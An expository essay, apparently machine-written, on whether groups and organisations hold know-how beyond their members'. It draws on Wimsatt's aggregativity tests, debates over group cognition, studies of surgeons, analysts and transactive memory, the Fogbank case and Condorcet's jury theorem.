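Suppose the pencil factory buys clay from a new supplier, and the leads now shrink by 10% instead of 5%. A lead pressed 2.1 mm thick bakes down to 1.89 mm and sits loosely in its groove. To end up at 2 mm, it has to start at about 2.22 mm (2 ÷ 0.9).

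In a small workshop, the person cutting the grooves might show the loose leads to the press operator, who tries wider holes until the leads fit. Birch's account applies well to them if each makes their work easy for the other to follow and knows how to adjust to the other's work. Palermos and Tollefsen's account could also cover them if their exchange is continuous enough. Habgood-Coote would say that they are answering the question of how to make pencils as they go. These two people know how to fit the parts together.

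In a larger factory, a manager may measure the baked leads, calculate the new width and send it to the press. The press operator and the person cutting grooves never respond to each other, so on Birch's account they have no joint know-how, although the manager and the press operator may have some. Palermos and Tollefsen's account also fits the case poorly, because orders go one way and there is little continuous interaction. Habgood-Coote's account handles it easily, because it treats "how should we put the sub-tasks together?" as one more part of the question, and the manager can answer that part. Here, knowing how the sub-tasks fit together is a further piece of individual knowledge, held by someone who may be unable to work the press. The planning committee in Bird's example presumably included people with this sort of knowledge about the shuttle.

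Suppose instead that the manager retired before the clay changed and left a sheet by the press marked "2.1 mm". Nobody else knows the reason for that figure, but the factory goes on making good pencils with the old clay. Birch could explain this as he explains the painted house, by earlier planning and individual skill. Habgood-Coote says that job roles or the layout of a production line can embody an answer that the company's designers worked out, so that workers need not know much about one another's tasks. This describes the factory well but fits awkwardly with his own conditions, which place the answers in the members. The press operator knows one figure and the person cutting grooves knows the other. The manager knew that the two figures fit together to make a working method. Nobody at the factory now knows this, though the fit remains part of how the factory is set up.

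When the new clay arrives, this factory produces loose leads until someone finds the cause. Some philosophers think know-how must be flexible enough that whoever has it can cope with a range of circumstances. They could say the factory lost some of its know-how when the manager left. Habgood-Coote requires less, and is willing to count even typing in a key code as know-how. On either view, the factory can make pencils from the old clay but can't yet make them from the new.

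Suppose a gauge measures every baked lead and a motor resets the width of the hole, while the press operator only loads the mixture. The factory could then adjust to the new clay without anyone noticing that the clay had changed. Hiller and Randall, who credit a police department with knowing what its computer works out, could say that the factory knows the right width. Kallestrup could reply that the gauge is part of the press operator's situation, and so of his complete competence. But the operator would then have a competence that he is unaware of and would lose by moving to another press. Whichever description is better, no one at the factory knows how wide the lead should be when it leaves the press.

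## What separates an emergent group property from a mere sum?

The pencil factory with the gauge and the motor adjusts to new clay although nobody there knows that the clay has changed. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argues that calling an ability like this emergent explains nothing. He accepts the claim that one thing emerges from another when it comes with a specific model, as when physicists derive chemistry from the interactions between atoms. He objects when "it's emergent" is the whole explanation. Someone who learns only that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about it. And if "emergent" means arising from the interaction of many smaller elements, the word applies to everything larger than a quark.

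*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon", because it implies that the whole has a property its smaller parts lack. That is true, but it tells us little, since a file cabinet also has properties its parts lack. A useful criterion would have to exclude some properties, and whether a property meets it should tell us something about how the group works.

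### Four tests for a mere sum

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt approaches the problem from the other end. He asks when a whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and counts a property as emergent when it falls short of that. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), he sets four conditions for an aggregative property:

- **Swapping.** The property stays the same when parts change places, or when equivalent parts replace them.
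- **Size.** Adding or removing parts changes the property in amount at most. Nuclear fuel fails this test, because enough of it in one place starts a chain reaction.
- **Regrouping.** The property stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and puts the parts back together in different subgroups.
- **No interaction.** The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property. Haemoglobin fails here, because its four units carry oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

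The table applies these conditions to a ship's crew, a set of estimates and the navigation team.

| | Crew's total weight | Accuracy of an average of independent estimates | Team's ability to make a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | no effect | no effect if the newcomer is equally accurate | a novice cannot replace the plotter |
| Size | changes in amount | changes in amount | one line gives no position, two give a position, three give a check |
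| Regrouping | no effect | no effect if larger subgroups count for more | bearing takers and plotter cannot make a fix separately |
| Interaction | none | none while people estimate alone | every step needs another member's work |

Total mass passes every test for aggregativity, and it is the only property in Wimsatt's table of examples that does. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room mixed than apart.

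Suppose five people estimate a ship's distance from shore and average their figures. Their errors are independent, have a standard deviation of 100 metres, and are as likely to be high as low. The average has a standard deviation of 100/√5, or about 45 metres, so it is typically more accurate than any one of the five people. The way the estimates are combined has little effect on this. If three people average their figures, the other two do the same, and someone averages the two results, the standard deviation rises only to about 46 metres, because each person in the pair counts for more than each person in the trio. Weighting the subgroups by size removes even that difference. So a group can outperform every member and still be close to a mere sum.

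This holds only if the five work alone. If they talk first and their errors become correlated at 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is about 77 metres. The average is calculated the same way, but the group's accuracy now depends on who influenced whom.

The navigation team fails all four tests, though not completely. The two bearing takers can swap places. The plotter could do a bearing taker's job, but a new bearing taker could not do the plotter's. In a crew whose members had all worked up through every job, any two could swap. Adding a fourth line of position to the usual three improves the check on the fix without changing what the team can do. Separating the people at the chart table from those on the wings of the bridge stops the team from making fixes. On a ship where a second team plots by radar, however, separating the two teams leaves each able to make a fix. Wimsatt stresses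 that a property may pass the tests for some ways of dividing a system into parts and fail for others, and thinks this is probably the most common situation.

### Emergent and fully explained

Wimsatt's standard example of emergence is an electronic oscillator. When a coil, a capacitor and a resistor are connected to a voltage source in the right way, the current swings back and forth, which none of the components does alone. Engineers can calculate the frequency from the parts. If the resistance is small, it is about 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance. With a coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad, the frequency is about 5,000 cycles a second. The oscillation depends on how the parts are connected, but the parts and their connections explain it completely.

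In *Aggregativity* (1997), Wimsatt says that most philosophical accounts make emergence incompatible with reduction, while most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. He follows the scientists. His condition is also easier to meet than weak emergence, because a property can be emergent in his sense even when a short formula is enough to calculate it. The navigation team's ability to fix the ship's position is emergent in this sense, although a description of who does what, and with which tools, fully explains it.

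Yudkowsky could object that this criterion still rules out very little. Wimsatt names mass, energy, momentum and electric charge as aggregative, and most other properties fail to be aggregative in some way. Wimsatt answers that the way a property fails is more informative than the label "emergent". If we know that the average depends on people estimating alone, we can predict that a discussion beforehand may spoil it. If we know which members of the navigation team can replace one another, we can predict which sailor's illness would stop the fixes. We can make these predictions from the particular failures without using the word "emergent".

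Wimsatt also warns that a property may look aggregative only because no one has varied the arrangement. In an ideal chain of amplifiers, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones, in any order. Suppose, though, that one amplifier doubles a signal but cannot put out more than 8 volts, while another multiplies a signal by five without any limit in this range. A 1-volt signal comes out at 10 volts if it goes through the doubler first, but at 8 volts if it goes through the doubler second. Someone who tested the pair only with weak signals would conclude that the order makes no difference.

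### Do some groups think?

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, use Wimsatt's conditions to argue that groups can have cognitive abilities of their own. They ask whether groups have abilities we already attribute to people, such as solving problems and remembering, rather than what makes a process cognitive in general. They argue that when members interact closely, these abilities depend on how the group is organised and go beyond an aggregate of what the members can do.

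One of their cases is a guessing game, which the philosopher Kirk Ludwig describes in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015) before criticising the argument. In the experiment, 106 people played in 18 groups. A computer picked a target between 51 and 100, and each player entered a number from 0 to 50. The group's numbers had to add up to the target. After each round, the players learned either how far off their sum was or only whether it was too high or too low.

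Suppose three players each enter 20 when the target is 75, and learn that their sum is 15 too low. If all three add 15, the sum rises to 105. If only one adds 15, they reach the target. Each player's correction would be right if nobody else reacted, so the players hinder one another. Wimsatt's last condition excludes such interference. In the experiment, some players came to react strongly and others hardly at all, and groups whose members differed more in this way improved more.

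In another case, each person in a network must choose a colour that none of their neighbours has. Groups solved this faster when people could see only their immediate neighbours' choices. Theiner and colleagues take this as evidence that the group's ability does not follow straightforwardly from its members' abilities, since one would expect more information to help. They also discuss the paths that walkers wear across a lawn and transactive memory systems, in which members divide up what to remember and know who knows what.

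The paths that walkers wear into the ground can come close to solving the hard mathematical problem of linking several points with the least total length of path. For four buildings at the corners of a square with 100-metre sides, two diagonal paths measure about 283 metres in total, while the shortest possible network has two junctions and measures about 273 metres. Walkers who like both short routes and trodden ground can wear an efficient network, although none of them is trying to minimise its length.

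Being emergent in Wimsatt's sense does not make a group property cognitive, since waves in water are emergent too. Theiner and colleagues therefore need a further principle, which is that a group carries out a cognitive process when it handles a task through a process we would accept as cognitive if it went on in one person's head. They add that anyone who rules this out in advance needs to explain why cognition should be "stuck" at one level of organisation.

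### Traits that disappear when the group splits up

Đorđević and Berber (2025), in *The Criteria for the Emergence of Collective Epistemic Traits*, propose a different test for intellectual virtues and vices such as carefulness or dogmatism. A group's trait is emergent if it meets three criteria. It must be new compared with the members' own traits. The individual members must not have acquired it, so it would vanish if they separated. And it must return if the same people reunite for a similar task, which shows that its first appearance was not a coincidence.

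Đorđević and Berber call a group's trait strongly emergent if no member has it, and weakly emergent if members have it but the group has more of it than all of them combined. Philosophers usually use these terms differently, and a trait that is strongly emergent in Đorđević and Berber's sense may still follow from the members and their interactions.

Đorđević and Berber illustrate a strongly emergent trait with a hypothetical pair of students writing a paper together. One is too fussy and the other too superficial, but each restrains the other's fault, so together they are studious. Their weakly emergent example is an old married couple who, by prompting each other, recall more about an event than they could separately. In the third example, three members of a team of ten scientists have the courage to admit an error in the team's published work, and they eventually persuade the other seven.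 Đorđević and Berber leave this case undecided because nobody knows how to add up three people's courage and compare the total with the team's.

The problem does not arise for the five estimates of distance. If we measure a person's precision as one divided by the variance of their errors, the precision of the average is exactly the sum of the five individual precisions. The average's precision exceeds every member's but not their total, so it is not new even in the weak sense.

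The two students' studiousness may not be a group trait. Đorđević and Berber say that working together temporarily changes them both. A reductionist could say that each student is disposed to work carefully alongside someone like the other, much as each of the Biglin brothers knows how to adjust to his brother's stroke. The pair's studiousness would then consist of two individual dispositions, even though neither student is studious alone.

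The navigation team shows how this test differs from Wimsatt's. The team's ability to fix the ship's position is emergent by his conditions, but it is not strongly emergent by Đorđević and Berber's, because a senior navigator can do it alone. Whether it is weakly emergent would depend on how many fixes the same people could make working separately. Đorđević and Berber accept that, by their criteria, a trait can also stop being emergent without any change in the group's performance, because the members have learned to do individually what they used to do only together.

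### Several agents or one?

Ludwig grants that groups can do what their members cannot and that their organisation matters, but he denies that this makes the group itself a thinker. He argues that solving a problem requires representing it as a problem and trying to solve it, and the walkers on the lawn do neither. Whatever paths they wore, one could describe some goal that those paths happen to meet. He compares the walkers to someone who stumbles on treasure while out for exercise, which does not count as solving the problem of how to pay off the mortgage.

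The players in the guessing game do share a goal, so Ludwig turns to what we mean when we say that a group did something. "We lifted a piano" could mean that each of us lifted a piano, in which case there were several liftings. Usually it means that there was one event, in which the piano went up, and that each of us contributed to it. Neither reading implies an additional lifter. In the same way, "we solved the puzzle" means that there was one solution and that each of us contributed to it. When one person lifts a piano, that person is its lifter, but it doesn't follow that when four people lift it, there is a fifth agent who does.

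Ludwig then presents a dilemma for the principle that compares a group's process with one in a single head. If two processes count as the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle leaves out the steps in between, which matter to whether something is thinking. If those steps do count, we must already know whether they are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head does not help us find out.

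The demand that critics explain why cognition is confined to one level doesn't apply to him, because he accepts that a group could in principle have a mind. He argues only that these cases don't show that any group has one. His argument also doesn't address the groups that List and Pettit describe, which hold positions that most of their members reject. And one of his examples depends on intuition. He imagines three people who solve a problem in succession, each spending a lifetime on it, and takes it as obvious that no group was thinking, since they were never alive at the same time. Bird, who thinks a scientific community can know something that is recorded only in its library, might not find that obvious.

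In *Varieties of Group Cognition*, Theiner defines group cognition more modestly, as collaboration on tasks such as remembering or deciding, in order to produce a result for the group. He wants to keep what was useful in the idea of a group mind without its stranger metaphysics. Ludwig has already called proposals of this kind true but trivial. The definition does settle very little about whether groups have minds. But the findings it covers are not trivial, since few people would have guessed that a group might solve the colouring problem faster when its members see less.

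### Does a group mind add anything?

The philosopher Robert Rupert objects on different grounds. His *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011) discusses an argument based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should not suppose more things exist than our explanations need. *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012), a thesis about his work, summarises the argument as the claim that for any explanation of intelligent behaviour that appeals to a group mind, there is a simpler one that mentions only individual minds. Once we know what each member of the navigation team does, adding that the team perceives the landmarks would not help anyone predict where the lines will cross.

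One reply is that the same reasoning would rule out individual minds, since an account of someone's neurons could in principle explain everything she does and make her beliefs superfluous too. Rupert could answer that psychologists' models of individuals succeed, while no one has an account of anybody's neurons that could replace them. But nobody has an employee-by-employee account of a large company either. The razor is most convincing where a short explanation in terms of individuals is already available, as it is for the navigation team.

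Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, also asks what would show that a group's "memory" is the same kind of thing as a person's. Psychologists have found many quirks in human memory, and it would be astonishing if a company shared them. If groups have a different kind of memory, something must still make both kinds memory. Rupert suggests looking at how scientists extend their models. Physicists start with an equation for an ideal pendulum, add terms for friction and an outside push, and get a family of equations that fits many different systems. That is good evidence that all those systems are oscillators. If small adjustments to a successful model of human thinking produced a successful model of a group, that would be similar evidence that the group thinks.

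In *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, Goldstone and Theiner (2017) argue that systems of the same kind can operate both within individuals and in groups, and that "smart people can provide the interacting parts for smart groups". One of their examples is lateral inhibition, in which units that favour one option suppress those that favour its rivals until a single option wins. Responding to a similar argument by List, Rupert says that a match in one small fragment of psychology, over a narrow range of cases, is hardly grounds for saying that two things are of the same kind.

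He wants the match to extend to how the parts work together. On his account, a cognitive system is a lasting set of mechanisms that contribute, in overlapping combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and they need not be inside one body. A person's ability to detect edges, for example, helps her both avoid obstacles and read. A team that assembles to make fixes and then disperses is a poor candidate, however well it catches its own errors. A company whose departments work together in different combinations to design products, hire people and fight lawsuits would be a better one.

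## Does an organisation keep its capability when its people leave?

A company like the one Rupert has in mind can outlive everyone who works there. If a fifth of its staff leave at random each year, about a third of today's employees will remain after five years and about a tenth after ten. Customers may notice no change in what the company makes.

This is only weak evidence that the capability belongs to the company and not to its employees, because people who leave can first teach their replacements, as a Navy plotter can teach the sailors below him. The company's capability could then be the sum of its members' knowledge at every moment and still outlast all of them.

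Cases where people move to a new employer, or leave without teaching anyone, are more informative. If a capability is only the sum of what individuals know, it should go with them and arrive intact at the new employer. Job changes are a common practical test of Wimsatt's abstract condition about swapping parts.

### Routines and the people who follow them

The best-known account of what a firm keeps when its people leave is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They called a firm's regular and predictable ways of doing things its routines, and compared them to a person's skills. They thought firms remember how to do things mainly by doing them. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, point out that some routines govern how a firm works now, while others guide how it changes.

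Suppose the press operator at the pencil factory puts one spare lead on every tray, and the person cutting grooves tries it in a strip before starting the next batch. If the operator leaves, the groove cutter will ask for the spare lead when it doesn't come. The new operator picks up the habit from that request, even if nobody explains what the lead is for. The routine can survive this way if either worker leaves, but probably not if both leave at once.

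In a 2005 essay, *Strategic Organization: A Field in Search of Micro-Foundations*, the management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected that explaining a firm's success by its routines explains one collective fact by another. It leaves out the individuals who create the routines and choose to follow them. Firms may also differ because different kinds of people join them. A bank with an admired research routine may succeed because it attracts good analysts, who would have done well anywhere and may have invented the routine.

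Felin and Foss disagree with Nelson and Winter about the source of the differences between firms. They can still accept that routines exist, since a routine is something people do. Following one person from firm to firm helps separate the effects of individual ability from those of routines, because her ability goes with her and the old firm's routines do not.

### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

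Huckman and Pisano studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, many of whom operated under contract at more than one hospital at almost the same time. The nurses, technicians and anaesthesiologists around them usually worked for only one. The data cover every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

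In 1995, one surgeon lost one of his 143 patients at one hospital and five of his 74 at another. His patients at the second hospital were sicker, but even after adjusting for that, the death rate there was five times as high. Huckman and Pisano chose this case because the difference was stark, and six deaths are too few to rule out chance. The second hospital might also have been worse for all patients.

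To deal with this, they used the patient's condition, the surgeon's overall record and the hospital's record to estimate each patient's chance of dying. They then tested whether including the surgeon's recent practice improved the estimate, counting operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. They estimated that ten more operations at the same hospital in the previous quarter were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, compared with less than 1% lower for ten more at other hospitals.

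The second estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 10% lower odds to 9% higher, so some of the benefit of practice may carry over elsewhere. But if practice counted equally everywhere, a gap this wide between the two estimates would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred.

Better equipment alone cannot explain the gap, because a better operating theatre helps every surgeon who uses it. The result also held when Huckman and Pisano allowed for differences in hospitals' underlying death rates. The remaining difference is specific to a particular surgeon at a particular hospital. It may come from familiarity, since experienced surgical teams often work with very little talk. It may also come from influence, because a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business can perhaps insist on its best anaesthesiologist.

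They tried to separate familiarity from influence by adding the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the analysis, as a rough measure of influence. The benefit of ten more operations at the same hospital fell from about 10% to 8%. The gap between practice there and practice elsewhere also became less certain, and would now come up by chance about 13 times in a hundred. So influence may well explain part of the effect, and the evidence for familiarity is only suggestive.

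Selection is harder to rule out. Surgeons may take more of their patients to the hospital where their operations already go well. Huckman and Pisano used the previous quarter's operations to reduce this problem, but a good match between a surgeon and a team can last for years. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a team suited the surgeon from the first day or learned to.

If familiarity does matter, a reductionist can easily explain why. The surgeon knows how this nurse works, and the nurse knows how this surgeon works, as in Birch's account of the two rowers. All of that knowledge is in individual people's heads, but it is of no use when the surgeon operates with a different nurse at another hospital.

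### Star analysts who change banks

Stock analysts' skills seem to consist entirely of what they know. When Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria interviewed analysts and their supervisors for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), 85% said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm. The researchers then followed 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Each had been ranked at least once in that period by *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that polls the money managers who use analysts' research. Analysts who change banks usually keep the same industry, clients and city, so little changes except the bank.

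In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The results differed greatly between kinds of move.

| Kind of move | Share of moves | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | lower for two years, then level with analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | about 25% | the largest fall |
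| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | often no fall, but no improvement |

*Can They Take It With Them?*, a research paper on star analysts who changed employers, reports that those who moved with colleagues showed no significant decline in performance. The decline was largest among those who moved alone or to weaker firms.

Neither an analyst's knowledge nor the bank can explain the table alone, because performance fell after some moves and did not improve when analysts moved to stronger banks. Some of the fall plainly came from losing other people and their tools. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. The two-year dip after moves between similar banks needs another explanation, most likely that newcomers have to learn new colleagues and systems, which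 is less of a task for analysts who bring their team along.

There are other explanations, though. Analysts tend to be ranked highly after unusually good years, and most people do a little worse after such a year whether or not they move. Comparing them with analysts who stayed helps correct for this, but those who leave are not a random sample. Using data on research analysts from the same years, Groysberg, Nanda and Prats found in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* (2007) that stars were more likely than other analysts to leave and start their own firms. An analyst who expects her industry to go out of fashion also has a good reason to accept a large offer now, and if she is right, her ranking would have dropped anyway.

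The rankings also measure more than analysis, because money managers score analysts on service and accessibility as well as forecasts. An analyst at a bank with a weaker sales force could therefore lose votes even if her reports were no worse. That would still count against the idea that a star's success is all her own, but she would be missing a sales team rather than knowledge.

Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that credited 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. Dividing performance this way treats the two contributions as separate amounts. The surgeons' results are a reason for caution, because they depended partly on the combination of a particular surgeon and a particular hospital, and it is unclear whether to credit that part to the surgeon or the hospital.

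Adding knowledge to a group can also make it perform worse. Groysberg and colleagues found that the team a star joined often suffered from conflict and poor communication for years. According to IESE Insight, Fabrizio Ferraro and Matteo Prato, who also studied financial analysts, suggest this is because a star's arrival draws resources away from lower-status colleagues, whose performance may then suffer.

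How much of their performance people can take to a new organisation probably depends on their work. *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that in American professional football, the nature of a job sometimes determines whether a player can repeat a great performance with another team. A player who kicks the ball alone would probably lose less by moving than one who has to catch a teammate's throws.

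### Remembering through other people

Psychologists have studied more directly what colleagues know about each other. In the 1980s Daniel Wegner proposed that couples divide the work of remembering, so that one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of the car. He called this a transactive memory system. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, complain that researchers often reduce the idea to "who knows what". In their account, the system includes the members' separate specialities, their common knowledge of who has which speciality, and the exchanges through which they pass new information to the right person and get it back when they need it.

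Wegner and his colleagues asked couples and pairs of strangers to remember a list of items from several categories. They told half the pairs which partner should take which categories and gave the rest no guidance. In *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, Huebner reports the average number of items each kind of pair remembered.

| | No guidance | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
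| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

When each partner was assigned categories to remember, pairs of strangers recalled two and a half more items and couples recalled over seven fewer. Better memories cannot explain this, since the couples outperformed the strangers without assigned categories but did worse than them with assigned categories. Wegner argues that the couples already had a tacit way of dividing up what to remember, and the experimenter's scheme interfered with it.

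Each partner's knowledge about the other loses its value when the other has gone. Huebner notes that people who lose a partner or close friend seem to keep an index to things that only the other person remembered. They feel that the answer exists but have nobody to ask. He compares this to the error message for a web page that no longer exists.

Liang et al. (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, applied the idea to work groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or alone. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those trained in groups worked with the same people again, while those trained alone worked with people new to them. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang et al. concluded from videotapes of the sessions that training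 together helped mainly because the groups had developed transactive memory systems.

But the groups that trained together may have done better because their members had had time to get used to one another, or because people learn better in company. Richard Moreland, one of Liang's co-authors, tested these explanations in later experiments. People who trained in a group and then built the radio with strangers did no better than people who had trained alone, and a team-building exercise did not help much. So people did not take the advantage of group training with them when they joined strangers.

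In another version, people trained alone, but the experimenters then told them in writing what each new teammate was good at. These groups did about as well as those that had trained together. At least for the radio task, written information about teammates' skills can therefore replace the part of a group's capability that usually comes from working together.

Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others in which some groups developed a transactive memory system and then exchanged one member for a newcomer. These groups tended to keep their old division of labour, which no longer matched the people present, and did worse on an assembly task. When the experimenters coached the groups to stop and think about who now knew what, the harm disappeared, and these groups did better than groups whose members had not changed. Although the departing member had taken some knowledge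 away, most of the damage came from the remaining members' outdated beliefs about the group, which they could correct in a short discussion.

Lewis and Herndon say that laboratory and field studies have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. But the evidence outside the laboratory is not always strong. *The Effect of Transactive Memory and Collective Efficacy on Aircrew Performance* reports one laboratory study and two field studies in which turnover damaged transactive memory. Transactive memory was positively linked to performance in all three, but the samples were too small for the link to reach statistical significance.

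Philosophers and communication scholars disagree about whether any of this is memory held by the group itself. Pavitt, in *Do Interacting Groups Perform Better Than Aggregates of Individuals?*, warns that the term may bring back the discredited idea of a group mind. Theiner (2013), in a paper also called *Transactive Memory Systems*, holds that group memory depends on processes in individual brains but cannot be reduced to them. The radio experiments are consistent with a modest version of either view. Everything the groups remembered was in some member's head or on paper, but the same people built worse radios in different groups.

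### Lasers that nobody could build from the instructions

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. The physicists were experts and had published articles to work from, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working one, and even that was not always enough.

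Part of what passed between them was skill that they would have struggled to describe. Collins later described another possibility, which he called unrecognised knowledge. An experimenter does something in a particular way and a visitor copies it, but neither realises that it matters. With the laser, it turned out that one of the electrical leads had to be short. A visitor who copied the layout of a working machine would get this right even if the owner never mentioned it.

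Differences in equipment and money would not explain why contact with a successful builder made the difference, though some poorer laboratories could have failed because they had the right instructions but the wrong parts. A better objection is that good physicists may also be good at making contacts. Collins's sample was small, and he did not assign anyone to visit or stay at home.

### What Britain lost with its operators

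The historian Mar Hicks describes a larger loss in *Programmed Inequality* (2017). In the 1940s and 1950s, women did most of the work of operating and programming computers in the British civil service, in low-paid grades with few prospects. As officials came to see computing as important to management, they tried to replace these women with young men they expected to rise. Hicks tells of a woman programmer who in 1959 trained two men with no computer experience. They went on to management posts, and she became an assistant below them.

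Many of the men did not want the work or did not stay. The government was short of skilled staff, so it looked for very large machines that a few people could run. It encouraged British manufacturers to merge and build them. By the time these machines were ready, customers increasingly wanted smaller ones. Hicks argues that Britain lost its computer industry partly because it discarded its trained workforce.

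The British case fits the sum-of-knowledge view better than the others do. The women knew how to run the machines, and officials pushed them out faster than they could train successors who would stay. It also has the most rival explanations. American firms had a much larger home market, and British governments made other mistakes in industrial policy. We can't know how the industry would have fared if Britain had kept its operators, so Hicks's evidence is stronger for the loss of skill in government offices than for the decline of a whole industry.

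### Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons complex made a secret material called Fogbank in the 1980s and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s. Later, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, problems with Fogbank cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008.

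The NNSA has denied the common story that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it quotes the GAO's statement that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The NNSA replies that it never lost the recipe, although the departures made it harder to build a new plant from scratch.

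Missing equipment and poor management explain a good deal. GAO found that the agency knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, experts and facilities, and had sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned, and work on a substitute came late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained people. Both sides had a stake in the answer, because supporters of new warheads were citing Fogbank as proof that the old ones could not be maintained.

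But planning does not seem to be the whole explanation. According to Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, found that the key was an impurity. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a weaker source, reports that the new plant used cleaning processes that had not existed when workers first made Fogbank, and that these removed a substance that had produced a necessary impurity. It adds that once the scientists knew the impurity mattered, they could control the quality of the material better than the original makers had.

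Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how it now preserves and shares what its staff know, including new ways of training weapons staff. Better archives and longer apprenticeships would probably have saved the agency time and money, but they would not have passed on the role of the impurity if the original makers were unaware of it. Bringing back every retired worker would have supplied the old recipe, which the agency says it still had. Those workers could have kept making good Fogbank with the old ingredients, but the cleaner ones would have puzzled them as much as they puzzled their successors.

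## Can a group's behaviour be derived from the rules its members follow?

The makers of Fogbank could not have predicted how cleaner ingredients would affect it, because they did not know everything that mattered in their process. Such ignorance makes any group hard to predict. To find out whether a group's behaviour could be derived by someone who knew what every member does, researchers have invented groups whose members follow known rules. They have also looked for animals simple enough for experiments to reveal the rules they follow.

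### A jury that needs only a formula

Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each is right with probability p, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. The majority is right whenever more than half the voters are, so its chance of being right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

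where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. For the three clerks on Monday, n was 3 and p was 0.729, which gave 82%.

Adding two voters shows why size helps. Write n as 2m + 1, and q for 1 − p. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the old group was within one vote of the opposite verdict. If m + 1 of the old voters were right and both newcomers are wrong, a right verdict becomes a wrong one. The probability of that is C(n, m) pᵐ⁺¹ qᵐ × q². If only m were right and both newcomers are right, they rescue the verdict, with probability C(n, m) pᵐ qᵐ⁺¹ × p². The difference is the gain from adding the pair:

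P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) (pq)ᵐ⁺¹ (p − q).

The gain is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. In a very large group the share of right votes is almost certain to be close to p, so if p is above one half the majority is almost certain to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are about 25% and 2%. So a group can far outperform its best member, and anyone who knows its size, its members' accuracy and the voting rule can predict this, at least when the group votes on a single question and the discursive dilemma cannot arise.

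### Voters who share their mistakes

Voters' errors can also be correlated while each voter is still right 60% of the time. In one variant, everybody copies the same newspaper on half of all questions, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time. They judge the other half for themselves. In another, the evidence is misleading on one question in five. Each voter is then right only 20% of the time on those questions and 70% on the rest, which again averages 60%.

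| Chance that the majority is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 60% | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Everyone copies one newspaper half the time | 60% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Misleading evidence on one question in five | 60% | 74% | 80% | 80% |

Misleading evidence has almost no effect on the accuracy of a group of 11 but lowers that of a group of 101 by about 18 percentage points. The larger group almost always reaches the verdict the evidence favours, even when that verdict is wrong. Shared errors had a similar effect on the five averaged estimates of a ship's distance from shore.

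As with the clerks, testing the voters one at a time would not tell the three groups apart, but anyone who also knew where the voters got their evidence could calculate every figure in the table.

### Working it out step by step

Where no formula like Condorcet's exists, a group's behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It can be derived only by simulation, which computes each step from the one before.

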